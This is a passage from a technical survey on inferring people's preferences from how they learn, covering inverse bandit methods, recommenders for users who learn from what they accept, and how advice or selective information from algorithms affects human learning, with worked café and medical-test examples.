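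To estimate the gaps between the arms, the observer has to use the order of the learner's choices and the rule behind them. Counting how often the learner chose each arm is simpler and is enough to rank the arms. But Guo and colleagues show that an estimate of the gaps based only on total counts, with one formula for every learner and arm, doesn't become accurate no matter how long the record gets.

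Some learners also explore in a way that tells the observer nothing useful about how much better one arm is than another. In Guo and colleagues' counterexample, the learner chooses at random for a fixed period and then commits to the arm with the best average. Over 10,000 rounds, this period might last about 460 rounds, and such a learner can still be consistent. But the learner stops exploring after the same number of rounds whether B is 10 or 40 percentage points worse than A, and almost certainly commits to A in both cases, so the observer learns only which arm won. Exploration helps the observer only if its timing depends on what the learner has experienced.

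### How accurate the observer can be

Guo and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every learning rule and every method of estimation. Take any set of arms that pay 0 or 1, with averages between 1/4 and 3/4. For each worse arm $i$, there is a second, similar set of arms such that on at least one of the two sets the observer's expected error about arm $i$ is at least

$$\frac{1}{16}\min\left\{\frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[n_i]}},\,1\right\},$$

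where $\mathbb{E}[n_i]$ is the expected number of times the learner tries arm $i$ in the original set. The limit holds even if the observer knows the learner's rule and the best arm's average reward.

The reason is that even an observer who saw the rewards couldn't estimate an average from $n$ of them with an error much smaller than $1/\sqrt n$. With 100 expected trials the bound is about 0.006, and with 400 it is about 0.003. An observer should expect much larger errors in practice, so the result is useful mainly for showing that halving the error requires four times as many trials of the worse arm.

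The estimates for the elimination and UCB learners come close to this limit. Their expected error is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\left(\mathbb{E}[n_i]\sqrt K\right)}{\mathbb{E}[n_i]}},$$

where $K$ is the number of arms, as long as the record is long enough. Apart from the constant and the slowly growing logarithm, this is the best possible rate.

It is therefore hard to infer how bad the worse arms are from the choices of people who learn efficiently, because the number of times they try a worse arm grows only as the logarithm of the number of rounds. Halving the error means quadrupling that logarithm, so an observer who had 100 rounds would need 100 million. In Guo and colleagues' simulations with four arms, the same pattern appeared within a single record, where the worst arms had the least accurate estimates because the learner tried them least. This is consistent with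 the earlier finding that the near-optimal Gittins index is informative, which concerned which arm is best rather than how bad the others are.

The numbers in the café example are also unrealistic for a person, who would need two and a half years of daily lunches to drop B. The method suits automated experiments better. Guo and colleagues tested it on simulated records of a search for the best way to charge a battery, using lifetimes based on real measurements and physical simulations. With 20 charging methods, the estimates of battery lifetime under each one improved as the record grew.

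### Beliefs and true rewards

People's choices vary from day to day, and they don't usually follow a fixed formula until the evidence against an option reaches a threshold. Guo and colleagues leave learners who randomize as an open problem. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) take up this case in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, but they try instead to recover the learner's current beliefs about the arms, which may be wrong.

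They start with a learner who holds a believed average $\mu_a$ and an uncertainty $\sigma_a$ for each arm and chooses arm $a$ with probability

$$q_a=v\left(\frac{\mu_a-\kappa}{\sigma_a}\right).$$

The function $v$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If $v$ is the normal cumulative distribution function, this rule approximates Thompson sampling. The threshold $\kappa$ is the same for every arm and takes whatever value makes the probabilities add up to 1.

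An observer who knows the probabilities can run the formula backwards:

1. Applying the inverse of $v$ to each choice probability gives $z_a=v^{-1}(q_a)$, which is how many units of uncertainty the arm's believed average lies above or below the threshold.
2. The believed average is therefore $\mu_a=\kappa+z_a\sigma_a$.
3. The observer doesn't know $\kappa$, but it cancels when one believed average is subtracted from another. The believed gap between the favorite and arm $a$ is $z_{\text{fav}}\sigma_{\text{fav}}-z_a\sigma_a$.

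Suppose a person chooses café A with probability 0.84 and café B with probability 0.16, and their uncertainty about each is 0.1. On the normal curve, 0.84 corresponds to a $z$ of about 1 and 0.16 to about −1. The person therefore believes A is better than B by 1 × 0.1 − (−1) × 0.1, or about 0.2.

The observer can calculate the uncertainties without seeing any rewards, provided they know the person's initial uncertainty and how much the rewards vary. In this model, the uncertainties otherwise depend only on how often the person has tried each arm. If the person's initial uncertainty about each café is 1, and their enjoyment of single lunches varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1, their uncertainty about a café falls to 0.1 after 99 lunches there.

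The answer of 0.2 also depends on the exact rule the person uses to choose. A person who follows Thompson sampling strictly would choose A 84% of the time with a believed gap of only about 0.14. If the observer used the approximate formula for this person, it would overestimate the gap by about 40%.

Even a perfect reconstruction shows only what the person thinks. The person whose neck was stiff on their only day with the better desk layout believes the worse one is better. Petriconi and colleagues' method would correctly recover that false belief, which is what an observer needs to predict tomorrow's choice. But an assistant has to decide which layout would serve the person best, and for that it needs the true averages.

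The person's beliefs about the options give the observer some evidence of which option really is better for them. In the café example, suppose the person started with a realistic prior and has updated it correctly. If they believe A is better by 0.2, with an uncertainty of 0.1 in their estimate for each café, there is about a 92% probability that A really is better. If they have been to each café only once or twice, their uncertainty is much larger, and the same believed gap is much weaker evidence.

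Guo and colleagues' method also first infers the learner's averages. It yields the true gap because their learners try each arm often enough for those averages to become accurate. Inferring the averages and inferring the true gap therefore give similar answers late in learning, but can give opposite answers after a single bad day.

Beliefs can be interesting in themselves. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2021) examines how doctors' ideas about allocating livers for transplant changed over the years. The observer sees each decision and the patient and organ features it depends on, but not how the doctors judged the result. From this record, the observer tries to recover the weight the doctors gave to each feature at each time. In the paper's illustration, policy-makers introduce a guideline that tells clinicians to rely on features A and B instead of C. The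 inferred weights show that A became important and B didn't, so the policy-makers know which part of the guideline to revise. They could not have learned this from an estimate of the weights that doctors ought to use.

### Why the method fails once a person has nearly settled

Inverting the choice probabilities becomes unstable as one of them approaches 1. The curve $v$ is almost flat there, so very different beliefs lead to nearly the same behavior. The table shows what happens if the observer overestimates the probability of choosing A by one percentage point, with the uncertainty about both cafés held at 0.1.

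| True probability of choosing A | Believed gap | Gap the observer infers if its estimate is 1 point too high |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 95% | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 98% | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.47 | infinite |

The last row shows a practical problem. If a person goes to A with probability 0.99, there is a 37% chance that they go there on all of the next 100 days. An observer who estimated the probability from that record alone would put it at 100% and conclude that the person thinks A is infinitely better.

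Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only rounds in which the person picks something other than their most frequent choice, and in which both that option and the favorite have at least a minimum probability of being chosen. A higher minimum makes the inversion more stable but leaves fewer rounds to use. In simulations with eight arms and a minimum of 40%, hardly any rounds qualified, because two of the eight arms had to account for at least 80% of the choices. As any successful learner settles on one option, the usable share of the record shrinks towards zero.

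The observer also has to estimate the probabilities, and one visit to A is compatible with a probability of 0.2 or 0.9. Petriconi and colleagues' main solution is a learner who updates only once per batch of choices, so that the probabilities stay fixed within each batch and the observer can count frequencies. With four arms and 20,000 choices in batches of 500, their bound guarantees with 95% confidence that every estimated probability is within about 9 percentage points of the true one. For the person who chooses A 84% of the time, an error of that size could put the observer's estimate of the believed gap anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.30. Batches of 2,000 reduce the possible error to about 4 points, but the learner then goes even longer without learning.

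People form new opinions before they have eaten 500 lunches, so Petriconi and colleagues also estimated the probabilities from the last 20, 50 or 100 choices of a learner who updates every round. The estimates generally improved as the learner settled, but this version has no guarantee, because the learner's beliefs may change within the window.

The method tolerates some mistakes in its assumptions. In one simulation, the observer assumed a variance for the learner's initial beliefs about one arm that was between a quarter and four times the correct value. The resulting errors were greatest early on and generally shrank as the learner gathered experience. They were worst when the mistake concerned the best arm, because every gap is measured from it. All of these learners were algorithms, so the results don't show how well the method would work on people.

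### Learning from someone who is getting better at a task

The inverse bandit is one of a family of problems in which an observer watches someone improve. *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Bob, who speaks no Japanese and watches his friend Alice learn a Japanese board game by playing against her grandfather. Bob wants to work out the aim of the game from how her play changes, and then play better than either of them.

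They prove that two successive versions of a learner's behavior can be enough to recover the reward function, apart from differences that don't affect which behavior is best. The result requires the learner to improve by choosing each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $Q$ is the action's value under the learner's previous behavior and $\alpha$ sets how much the learner randomizes. For a choice between A and B with no later consequences, the difference in reward is $\alpha\ln(q_A/q_B)$, where $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the probabilities of choosing each option. If those probabilities are 0.84 and 0.16, the difference is 0.50 when $\alpha$ is 0.3 and 1.16 when $\alpha$ is 0.7. An observer who has the wrong $\alpha$ still ranks the options correctly but gets the size of the difference wrong.

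This learner resembles Alice more than someone discovering a taste, because its estimate of $Q$ is exact and it never draws the wrong conclusion from an unlucky day. Jacq and colleagues also tested their method in a grid world with learners that improve in other ways. An observer trained on the inferred rewards outscored three of the four types of learner. The exception was Q-learning, which learns from the rewards it happens to receive and so comes closest to ordinary trial and error. The observer averaged 3.65 and the Q-learner 3.99, but scores varied enough between runs that the difference could be chance.

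*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives an example in which a learner's behavior can reveal preferences that an expert's behavior hides. Suppose a person can press one of two buttons, and each gives an apple or a banana with equal probability. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so their choices contain no information about which fruit they like. Someone who doesn't know it might get an apple from the first button and press it again because they wrongly think it is more likely to give apples. An observer who sees the fruit can infer that they probably like apples.

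Giles and Chan also repeated the test of wrong assumptions in a small grid world with 25 possible sets of preferences. After watching 181 attempts, an observer who treated a learner as an expert gave the correct set a probability only slightly above the initial 4%. The earliest attempts misled the observer most. Giles and Chan think this justifies letting people practice before researchers start recording them, as is common in this field. But leaving out the practice attempts discards the exploratory choices that Guo and colleagues found so useful, so it makes sense mainly for observers who can't model learning.

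### What the observer has to know about the learner

All of these methods replace the assumption that the person has finished learning with an assumption about how they learn, which is sometimes very specific. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) needs only a record of situations and actions, but the learner must improve by small steps of a standard gradient method, and the observer must know the step size. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) describes an observer who sees the parameters of the learner's behavior after every update, which is possible with software but not with a person.

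| Method | What the observer must know or assume about the learning rule | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | The complete rule, including how random it is | Probabilities for the true average rewards |
| Guo and colleagues | Whether the learner uses elimination or UCB, and the constants in the rule | True gaps between the arms |
| Petriconi and colleagues | Roughly how beliefs become choice probabilities, the learner's initial uncertainty and how much rewards vary | Believed gaps during exploration |
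| Hüyük and colleagues | Either that beliefs follow Bayes' rule or only that behavior changes smoothly | How beliefs changed over time |
| Jacq and colleagues | That each change in behavior is an improvement of a particular form | A reward function with the same best behavior |

If Guo and colleagues' observer knows the type of rule but not its constants, it can still recover the relative sizes of the gaps. It could tell that B is twice as far behind A as C is, but not whether either difference matters much.

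Giles and Chan found that in most of their cases the observer did well as long as it modelled the person as a learner, even if it got the details of the learning rule wrong. Chan and colleagues' results on assistants seem less encouraging, since the wrong learning rule often did harm. However, Giles and Chan varied the settings within one family of rules, while Chan and colleagues swapped one kind of rule for another. An observer can probably still do well if it is wrong about how fast someone learns, but not if it is wrong about whether a second visit to a café means that they liked it or are still unsure.

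These methods also assume that the learner can pick any option at any time, but people using a recommender system can usually try only what it shows them.

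## Recommending to users who learn from what they accept

In the assistive bandit, the assistant can pull any arm. A recommender system has less control over what a person experiences, because it can only propose items, which the person may refuse. The person also has less control, because they can choose only among the items it shows them. As before, only the person feels the reward.

Most recommenders assume people can judge an item correctly before they try it. Two models by the same research group drop this assumption.

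### A person who rejects only what is clearly worse

The first model comes from *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021). The system recommends one of $K$ items in each round, and the user finds out how much they enjoy the item only if they accept it. The system observes only whether the user accepts. It has to identify the best item in as few recommendations as possible, with at most a small probability $\delta$ of being wrong.

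The person keeps a confidence interval for each item, meaning a range of plausible values for its average reward. In the simplest version, the interval for item $i$ is

$$\bar\mu_i\pm\sqrt{\frac{2\alpha\ln n}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar\mu_i$ is the person's average for the item so far, $n$ is the number of recommendations they have accepted in total, and $n_i$ is the number they have accepted for this item. The exploration parameter $\alpha$ sets how open-minded they are. They reject an item only if its whole interval lies below the interval of some other item.

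Suppose a delivery app recommends cafés to someone who scores each lunch out of ten. Their scores for the same café vary with a standard deviation of one point. With $\alpha=1$, the cafés might stand as follows after 50 lunches.

| Café | Lunches | Average score | Interval | Answer if the app recommends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39 | 7.0 | 6.6 to 7.4 | accept |
| B | 10 | 5.5 | 4.6 to 6.4 | reject |
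| C | 1 | 4.0 | 1.2 to 6.8 | accept |

The person accepts C, which they have liked least so far, and rejects B. An acceptance can therefore mean that they like a café or that they hardly know it, and the app can't distinguish the two. A rejection is more informative because they reject a café only when their experience clearly shows that another is better.

But a rejection is less reliable when the user has little experience. With $\alpha=1$, the probability that a café's interval misses its true average after $n$ lunches is at most $2/n$, which is one in five after 10 lunches and one in 500 after 1,000. An app that dropped a café at the first refusal could easily lose the best one in the first week.

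Yao and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm with two phases:

1. Build up experience. The system recommends one item until the person rejects it, then moves to the next. Once the person has rejected every item, it starts again with all of them. It ignores what the rejections might imply and continues until the person has accepted about $(2K/\delta)^{1/\alpha}$ recommendations.
2. Eliminate. The system always recommends the remaining item with the fewest acceptances and drops an item for good at its first rejection. The last item left is its answer.

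The first phase annoys the person less than one might expect. By the time they have rejected every item once, their highest average must have fallen, because they rejected each item when another looked clearly better. The averages can't keep falling, so the number of full rounds of rejections grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of acceptances.

Nobody wants the same film recommended 30 times in a row. Yao and colleagues answer this objection by saying that an item in the model stands for a category, such as documentaries. That makes the repetition plausible, but it means the algorithm finds a user's favorite category rather than their favorite film.

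### Why greater certainty is expensive

With $\alpha=1$, the number of recommendations needed grows in proportion to $1/\delta$. A bandit player who sees the rewards and can pull any arm needs a number proportional to $\ln(1/\delta)$. The difference is large when $\delta$ is small:

| Permitted error | $1/\delta$ | $\ln(1/\delta)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 100 | 4.6 |

Going from 10% to 1% multiplies the first quantity by ten but only doubles the second. With five cafés, the first phase grows from 100 accepted lunches to 1,000, or almost three years of daily orders. This phase is shorter for a more exploratory person, because its length depends on $\delta^{-1/\alpha}$. At $\alpha=2$, the same step multiplies its length by only about 3.2. The second phase is longer for such a person, because someone with wide intervals is slow to reject anything.

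Yao and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this growth, because a user's first impression of an option can be very unlucky. Suppose every lunch at the favorite café of the person in the example scores exactly that café's average, and their one lunch at a new café scores 3 points lower. They refuse the new café until they have accepted about 20 lunches in all. If that lunch scores 4 points lower instead of 3, they refuse it until they have accepted about 2,100, because the interval for the new café widens only with the square root of the logarithm of the total number of lunches accepted.

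The probability of a first impression $x$ standard deviations too low shrinks roughly as $e^{-x^2/2}$, while the number of lunches before the person tries the café again grows roughly as $e^{x^2/2}$. Recovering from all but the unluckiest fraction $\delta$ of first impressions therefore takes about $1/\delta$ lunches. Until then, the app gets the same refusals whether the café is bad or the person was unlucky. The formal proof uses two problems with different best items in which the person's answers are identical with probability at least $2\delta$, so any algorithm that stops too early has to guess.

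Yao and colleagues attribute the extra loss to the system seeing choices instead of rewards, but in their proof the person's right to refuse matters at least as much. Seeing the terrible score would have given the app even more reason to rate the café as bad. To discover the mistake, the app needs the person to have a second lunch there, which it can't require. The assistant in the assistive bandit can, so scheduled trials can correct a bad first impression.

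The theorem describes what happens when $\delta$ is very small. At ordinary error rates, the number of recommendations needed can grow more slowly as the permitted error shrinks. In simulations with 100 items and $\alpha=1$, the algorithm needed an average of 10,449 recommendations for a permitted error of 10% and 20,344 for 1%, which is less than twice as many. At 10%, most of the recommendations came in the second phase, whose length grows only logarithmically. Halving the permitted error from 1% to 0.5% raised the average to 40,246, with almost all of the recommendations in the first phase.

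The algorithm found the best item in every one of those simulated problems, so its first phase is probably longer than necessary. A standard algorithm that treats each answer as an independent sample of the item's quality needed 27,548 recommendations at the 1% setting and failed 7% of the time. It relied on early answers and often kept recommending the wrong items for the rest of the run.

Real people don't compute intervals, so Yao and colleagues also tried simulated people who decided at random in a tenth of the rounds. The method still worked if it dropped an item only after several rejections. With 100 items and a permitted error of 5%, it succeeded 96.5% of the time. This suggests that the method can tolerate occasional carelessness, but the test didn't cover people who follow a different rule altogether.

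### Choosing between two items

The first model treats every item separately, so trying one spicy dish teaches a person nothing about the next. *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes each item by $d$ features, such as spiciness or sweetness. A person's taste is a list of $d$ weights, one for each feature, and their average enjoyment of an item is the weighted sum of its features. The person doesn't know these weights and estimates them from what they have consumed.

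In each round, the system shows two items and records which one the person takes. The person chooses by comparing how much they expect to enjoy each item, adjusted for uncertainty. The adjustment is larger for items unlike anything they have had before. A curious person adds it and a cautious person subtracts it, and the same person may do either from one day to the next. The model's only assumption about learning is that the person's estimates improve for the kinds of item they have experienced.

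Errors in this model can reinforce themselves. Suppose someone's only spicy meal was badly cooked. When the app offers them a spicy dish and a mild one, they choose the mild one, so the app infers that they dislike spice and shows them fewer spicy dishes. Their opinion of spice still rests on one meal, so they turn down any spicy dish that does appear, which strengthens that inference. Yao and colleagues call this a "vicious circle". In the assistive bandit, the assistant blocks the experience that would correct the person, whereas here the person turns it down and the app's next recommendations make another chance less likely.

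### Cutting down the possible tastes

The algorithm for this model adapts the ellipsoid method, an old technique for solving linear programs. The system starts with a ball that contains every possible taste. It then shows the person two items that differ along a direction in which its estimate is still very uncertain, and the person's choice indicates which side of a dividing plane their taste is probably on. The system discards the other side, draws the smallest ellipsoid (a stretched ball) around what is left, and repeats. If the person knew their own taste perfectly, the number of questions needed to estimate it within an error $\epsilon$ would grow only as $d^2\ln(d/\epsilon)$.

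A learner's answers may be wrong, and a wrong cut could discard their true taste. Yao and colleagues deal with this in three ways:

- Cut. If the person has enough experience with the features in question, the system cuts, but it leaves a margin on the discarded side for their possible error.
- Explore. If their experience is too thin for a useful cut, the system postpones it and gives them experience of the features they know least.
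- Exploit. After a preset number of rounds, it recommends the item that looks best and stops asking.

The exploring step gets around the problem of refusal by offering two items at opposite extremes of the least familiar feature, such as a very spicy dish and a very bland one. Whichever the person takes, they learn something about how much they like spice. This works only because, in the model, the person has to take one of the two, whereas someone using a real app can close it without choosing either.

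### How much slow learning costs

The regret of this algorithm over $T$ rounds is at most of the order of

$$d^2\,T^{1/2+\gamma},$$

apart from constants and logarithms. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1/2, measures how imperfectly the person learns and decides. It is close to 0 for someone who estimates their taste by standard statistics and explores moderately. As it approaches 1/2, their errors hardly shrink at all.

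The exponent comes from balancing two costs. Leave $d$ aside and suppose the system explores for $T_0$ rounds.

1. Exploring costs regret in proportion to $T_0$.
2. Afterwards, the error in the person's estimate of their taste is of the order of $T^{\gamma}/\sqrt{T_0}$.
3. A slightly wrong idea of someone's taste leads to a slightly wrong item, and the loss grows with the square of the error. Over the remaining rounds this adds up to about $T\times T^{2\gamma}/T_0$.
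4. The two costs are equal when $T_0=T^{1/2+\gamma}$, so the total is of that order too.

For 10,000 rounds, the factor that depends on $T$ is as follows.

| $\gamma$ | $T^{1/2+\gamma}$ | Average per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Approaching 0.5 | approaching 10,000 | approaching 1 |

The system can explore in a vanishing share of its rounds if the user learns well, but if the user barely learns, it would have to explore almost all the time, and the guarantee becomes worthless. The bound also grows with $d^2$, so doubling the number of features used to describe each item quadruples it.

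The squared loss in the third step depends on the assumption that the catalogue has items close to every possible combination of features, and that the best item doesn't change sharply as taste changes. This might be nearly true of a streaming service with thousands of films, but not of a street with five cafés.

Yao and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret below about $\sqrt T$, which matches their result only when $\gamma$ is close to 0. Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, settled how regret depends on $T$ in the other cases. They let the error in a person's comparisons shrink as $t^{\rho-1}$ over rounds $t$ and showed that regret must then grow at least as fast as $d\max\{\sqrt T,T^{\rho}\}$. With $\rho=1/2+\gamma$, this has the same dependence on $T$ as the 2022 bound, so regret does grow that fast with slow learners in the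 worst case. It is still unknown whether the second factor of $d$ is necessary for this model.

The worst-case result is pessimistic because its proof uses errors arranged to hide the person's true taste as well as possible, and few people make errors like that. Cheng and colleagues also assume that errors shrink over time whatever the system recommends. This makes the proofs easier but removes the feedback loop, since a person who never sees a spicy dish would still become a better judge of spice.

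### When the system knows more than the person

An older line of research, incentivised exploration, also studies how a platform can get people to try things. In that setting, the platform has the information because it has heard from earlier customers. Each new customer visits once and wants the best option for today, so nobody volunteers to experiment for the benefit of later customers. The platform therefore gets them to experiment by revealing only part of what it knows.

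Suppose an established café is equally likely to please people 90% or 30% of the time, while a new one is expected to please them 50% of the time. Without recommendations, everyone picks the established café, which they expect to enjoy 60% of the time. Its first customers tell the app whether it is good or poor. If it is poor, the app recommends the new café to everyone who follows. If it is good, the app still recommends the new café to half of the next customers, as an experiment. A customer who is recommended the new café can work out that the established one is poor with probability 2/3. They now expect to enjoy the established café 2/3 × 30% + 1/3 × 90% = 50% of the time, the same as the new one, so they have no reason to refuse.

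This method depends on the customer believing that the app may have information they lack. In both of Yao and colleagues' models, the app has less information than the person and learns only from their answers, so it has nothing to reveal or withhold. The person in these models also comes back every day and benefits from their own experiments, so a good recommender has to give them useful experience but doesn't have to persuade them to make sacrifices for strangers.

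*Deviation-Based Learning* (2021) covers another case in which people have the useful information. Expert users often depart from the advice of a poorly trained recommender, and the recommender learns from those departures. It can treat an expert's refusal as reliable because the expert already knows better. When the user is still learning, the system has to wait until refusals become reliable.

### When the system doesn't want the person to learn

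Yao and colleagues' recommenders try to find what is best for the person, but a seller may prefer a customer who stays mistaken. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models a consumer who estimates the value of each good from bundles that a provider puts together, using ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to data.

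Someone might think that a café's soup is worth 6 points to them and its bread 2, when each is really worth 4. If the café only serves the two together, they expect 8 points and get 8 on average, so their separate estimates don't improve however often they eat there. If they could order the soup on its own, they would begin to correct their estimates immediately.

Della Lena and colleagues prove that the consumer learns their true tastes in the long run only if the bundles keep adding information about every good and every combination of goods. Among bundles of a fixed size, serving each good alone and equally often minimises the total error. Even a provider who knows nothing about the consumer's mistakes can slow learning by repeating the combinations the consumer has had most often, as lists of popular items tend to do, or speed it up by breaking those combinations apart.

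A monopolist earns more by preserving customers' mistake if the product they overvalue is more profitable than the best product would be if they knew its true value. This result describes incentives and doesn't show that any platform acts on them. Della Lena and colleagues apply their formulas to 680 films, using box-office earnings as a stand-in for a single imaginary viewer's enjoyment, but they present this as an illustration, not a test.

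### What real users do

No one appears to have tested either of Yao and colleagues' algorithms with real people, or fitted either model to real people's data. Both papers use synthetic data, as do Cheng and colleagues. The closest evidence comes from MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but doesn't show them.

Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, followed more than 1,000 users of a film recommendation site for six months. For each user, they took the 750 films the site would have recommended most strongly and divided them at random into three groups. The site could recommend films from the first group. It only asked users questions about films in the second, which drew attention to those films without endorsing them. It did neither for the third. People watched about 3.0% of the films in the first group, 1.4% in the second and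 1.2% in the third. Most of the effect of a recommendation therefore came from something other than making people notice the film.

Part of that effect came from the information in the recommendations. When people were very unsure about a film, a recommendation made them less unsure and moved their expected rating towards the site's prediction. Neither of Yao and colleagues' models includes this, since people in them learn only by consuming. Being able to inform people before they consume gives a real recommender an advantage, but it also makes an acceptance harder to interpret, because the person may be trusting the site's opinion instead of their own.

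Watching a film seemed to change what people believed about similar films, while a recommendation alone did not. This fits the second model's assumption that experience carries over between items with shared features. People were also more likely to watch films they felt sure about. In the first model, uncertainty about an item can only make a person more willing to accept it. These users look more cautious than that model allows, though they were choosing from a large catalogue rather than answering yes or no to one suggestion. The second model can represent such caution because its allowance for uncertainty can be negative.

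*The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2024) now provides better data. It contains users' predictions, collected from March 2023 to May 2024, of how they would rate films they hadn't seen, along with how certain they were. It also records what the site recommended to them and how they rated the films they did see. Researchers could use it to check whether people's predictions about a genre improve as they watch more of it, and whether they turn down unfamiliar films or try them. Only users who chose to respond are included, and their answers mostly concern popular films, so the data may be least informative about unfamiliar items, where the models matter most.

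## What help does to people's own learning

An assistant can change what people learn without overriding their choices. It might suggest an option, decide which facts they see, or do the hard part of a task for them. Researchers have tested such help on real people, mostly in games, arithmetic and puzzles, which have right answers and scores.

### Advice that people rarely take

The 52 people in Pandya and colleagues' slot-machine experiment played the 30-pull game alone and with each of four advisers. In every round with an adviser, the person named the machine they wanted, saw the adviser's suggestion light up, and could then pull any machine. Unlike the assistant in the assistive bandit, which chooses the machine without seeing the payouts, the adviser saw the payouts but could only make suggestions.

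Two of the advisers were epsilon-greedy algorithms, with ε at 0.1 and 0.9, and the third was UCB. The fourth was a "horizon-aware" UCB, which multiplies the uncertainty bonus by a factor that falls steadily from 1 on the first pull to 0 on the last, so it shifts from ordinary UCB to purely greedy choices.

Ordinary UCB and the horizon-aware version were only 1 point of regret apart when each played alone, but Pandya and colleagues found that people did 6 points better on average with the horizon-aware version as their adviser. It was the only adviser that improved on people's unaided scores, and people advised by it also did better than it did alone. An algorithm that played poorly alone could still be a passable adviser. The algorithm with ε at 0.1 had 13 points more regret than UCB when each played alone, yet people did about 2 points better with it than with UCB, a difference that could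 be chance.

People switched to the adviser's machine on the spot only about 4% of the time, or roughly once a game. The advice affected their later choices, which they made before seeing the next suggestion. To measure this effect, Pandya and colleagues counted how many pulls passed before a person picked a machine the adviser had suggested. For games people had played alone, they worked out what the adviser would have suggested. People playing alone took 5.4 pulls on average to pick the horizon-aware adviser's choice, while people who saw its suggestions took fewer than 2. With the ε = 0.1 adviser, the delay was about 2.5 pulls whether or not people saw the suggestions, so it mostly suggested what they were about to do anyway.

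Some of the benefit seemed to depend on how a person explored. In their unaided games, 21 people explored widely and then turned greedy, much like the horizon-aware adviser. Of these, 57% had their best score with that adviser and 7% with the ε = 0.1 adviser. Another 31 people explored at a steady rate, more like the ε = 0.1 algorithm, and for them the figures were 16% and 39%.

This isn't enough to conclude that everyone should have an adviser that explores as they do. In the second group, the people who did better with the ε = 0.1 adviser gained 13 points on average from it, while those who did better with the horizon-aware one gained 19. Averaged over that group, the two advisers were about equally good. Pandya and colleagues also sorted people into the groups by hand, and a best score over 30 pulls depends a lot on luck.

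The adviser stayed until the end of each game, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone later played better alone. But it shows that a designer can't measure the influence of advice by counting how often people accept it. This also matters for inferring preferences. If an app suggests a café on Monday and the person goes there on Thursday, an observer who treats the choice as the person's own idea has overlooked the suggestion.

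### Accuracy now or learning later

An assistant also affects learning when it decides what information people see. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, model a doctor who estimates each patient's risk from test results. An algorithm chooses the tests, and the doctor interprets them. Each test $i$ has a true weight $a_i$ in the risk, and the doctor believes the weight is $h_i$. If the tests are independent and the doctor has the average risk right, the expected squared error is

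$$\sum_{\text{hidden tests}}a_i^2\;+\;\sum_{\text{visible tests}}(h_i-a_i)^2.$$

A hidden test adds to the error because the doctor lacks its information, and a visible test adds to it because the doctor misreads the result. Noti and colleagues give an example with three tests:

| Test | True weight | Weight the doctor gives it | Error if hidden | Error if shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
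| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

For a single patient, the algorithm should hide test 1, even though it is the most informative, because the total error is then 0.0925, compared with 0.2525 if the doctor sees all three tests. But a doctor who never sees test 1 will never learn to read it. Suppose the doctor learns a test's true weight after seeing it once. Showing all three tests adds 0.2525 of error for the first patient and none afterwards, while hiding test 1 adds 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for each later one. Hiding test 1 therefore gives a lower total error after two patients (0.1825 compared with 0.2525), but a higher one after three (0.2725 compared with 0.2525).

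The best policy therefore depends on the algorithm's patience, $\delta$, which is the weight of each patient relative to the one before. It can also stand for the chance that there will be another patient at all. Write $I=a_i^2$ for what the test is worth to someone who reads it correctly and $D=(a_i-h_i)^2$ for the initial cost of misreading it. Suppose the doctor's error about the weight shrinks to a fraction $w$ of its previous size each time they see the test. If $D$ is larger than $I$ and the number of tests is unlimited, the algorithm should show the test when

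$$\delta>\frac{D-I}{D-w^2I}.$$

For test 1, the threshold for $\delta$ is 0.64 if the doctor learns at once, 0.70 if the error halves each time, and 0.90 if it shrinks by only a tenth. If $\delta$ is the chance of another patient, these thresholds correspond to an average of about 3, 3 and 10 patients. Teaching a slow learner is worthwhile only if the work will go on for some time. An algorithm that optimizes only for today's patient never teaches anyone a test they misread this badly.

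Noti and colleagues prove that the algorithm can do best by showing the same set of tests from the first patient onward. Suppose it plans to show set B today and switch permanently to set A tomorrow. If delaying A by one day is worthwhile, so is delaying it by another, because the doctor will by then read the tests in B slightly better and the new tests in A will be no easier than before. So the algorithm can do at least as well by starting A today or by never switching.

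This conclusion fails when the tests are correlated and, as Guan and colleagues assume, the doctor guesses the hidden results from the visible ones. Suppose two tests have the same true weight $a$ and a correlation of 0.8, and each patient can have only one of them. The doctor initially gives both a weight of zero. If the algorithm always shows the first test, the doctor never learns that the second matters, and the expected squared error settles at $a^2$. If the doctor has learned both weights, they can estimate the second result from the first and weight that estimate correctly, which reduces the error to $a^2(1-0.8^2)$, or $0.36a^2$.

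The best fixed set can be worse than the best varied plan by a factor that grows without limit as $\delta$ approaches 1, even when the correlations are weak. Guan and colleagues prove this with a case where seeing a test once would permanently correct a doctor's bad mistake. A fixed policy either never shows the doctor that test or always shows it in place of a better one.

### Trying to teach people

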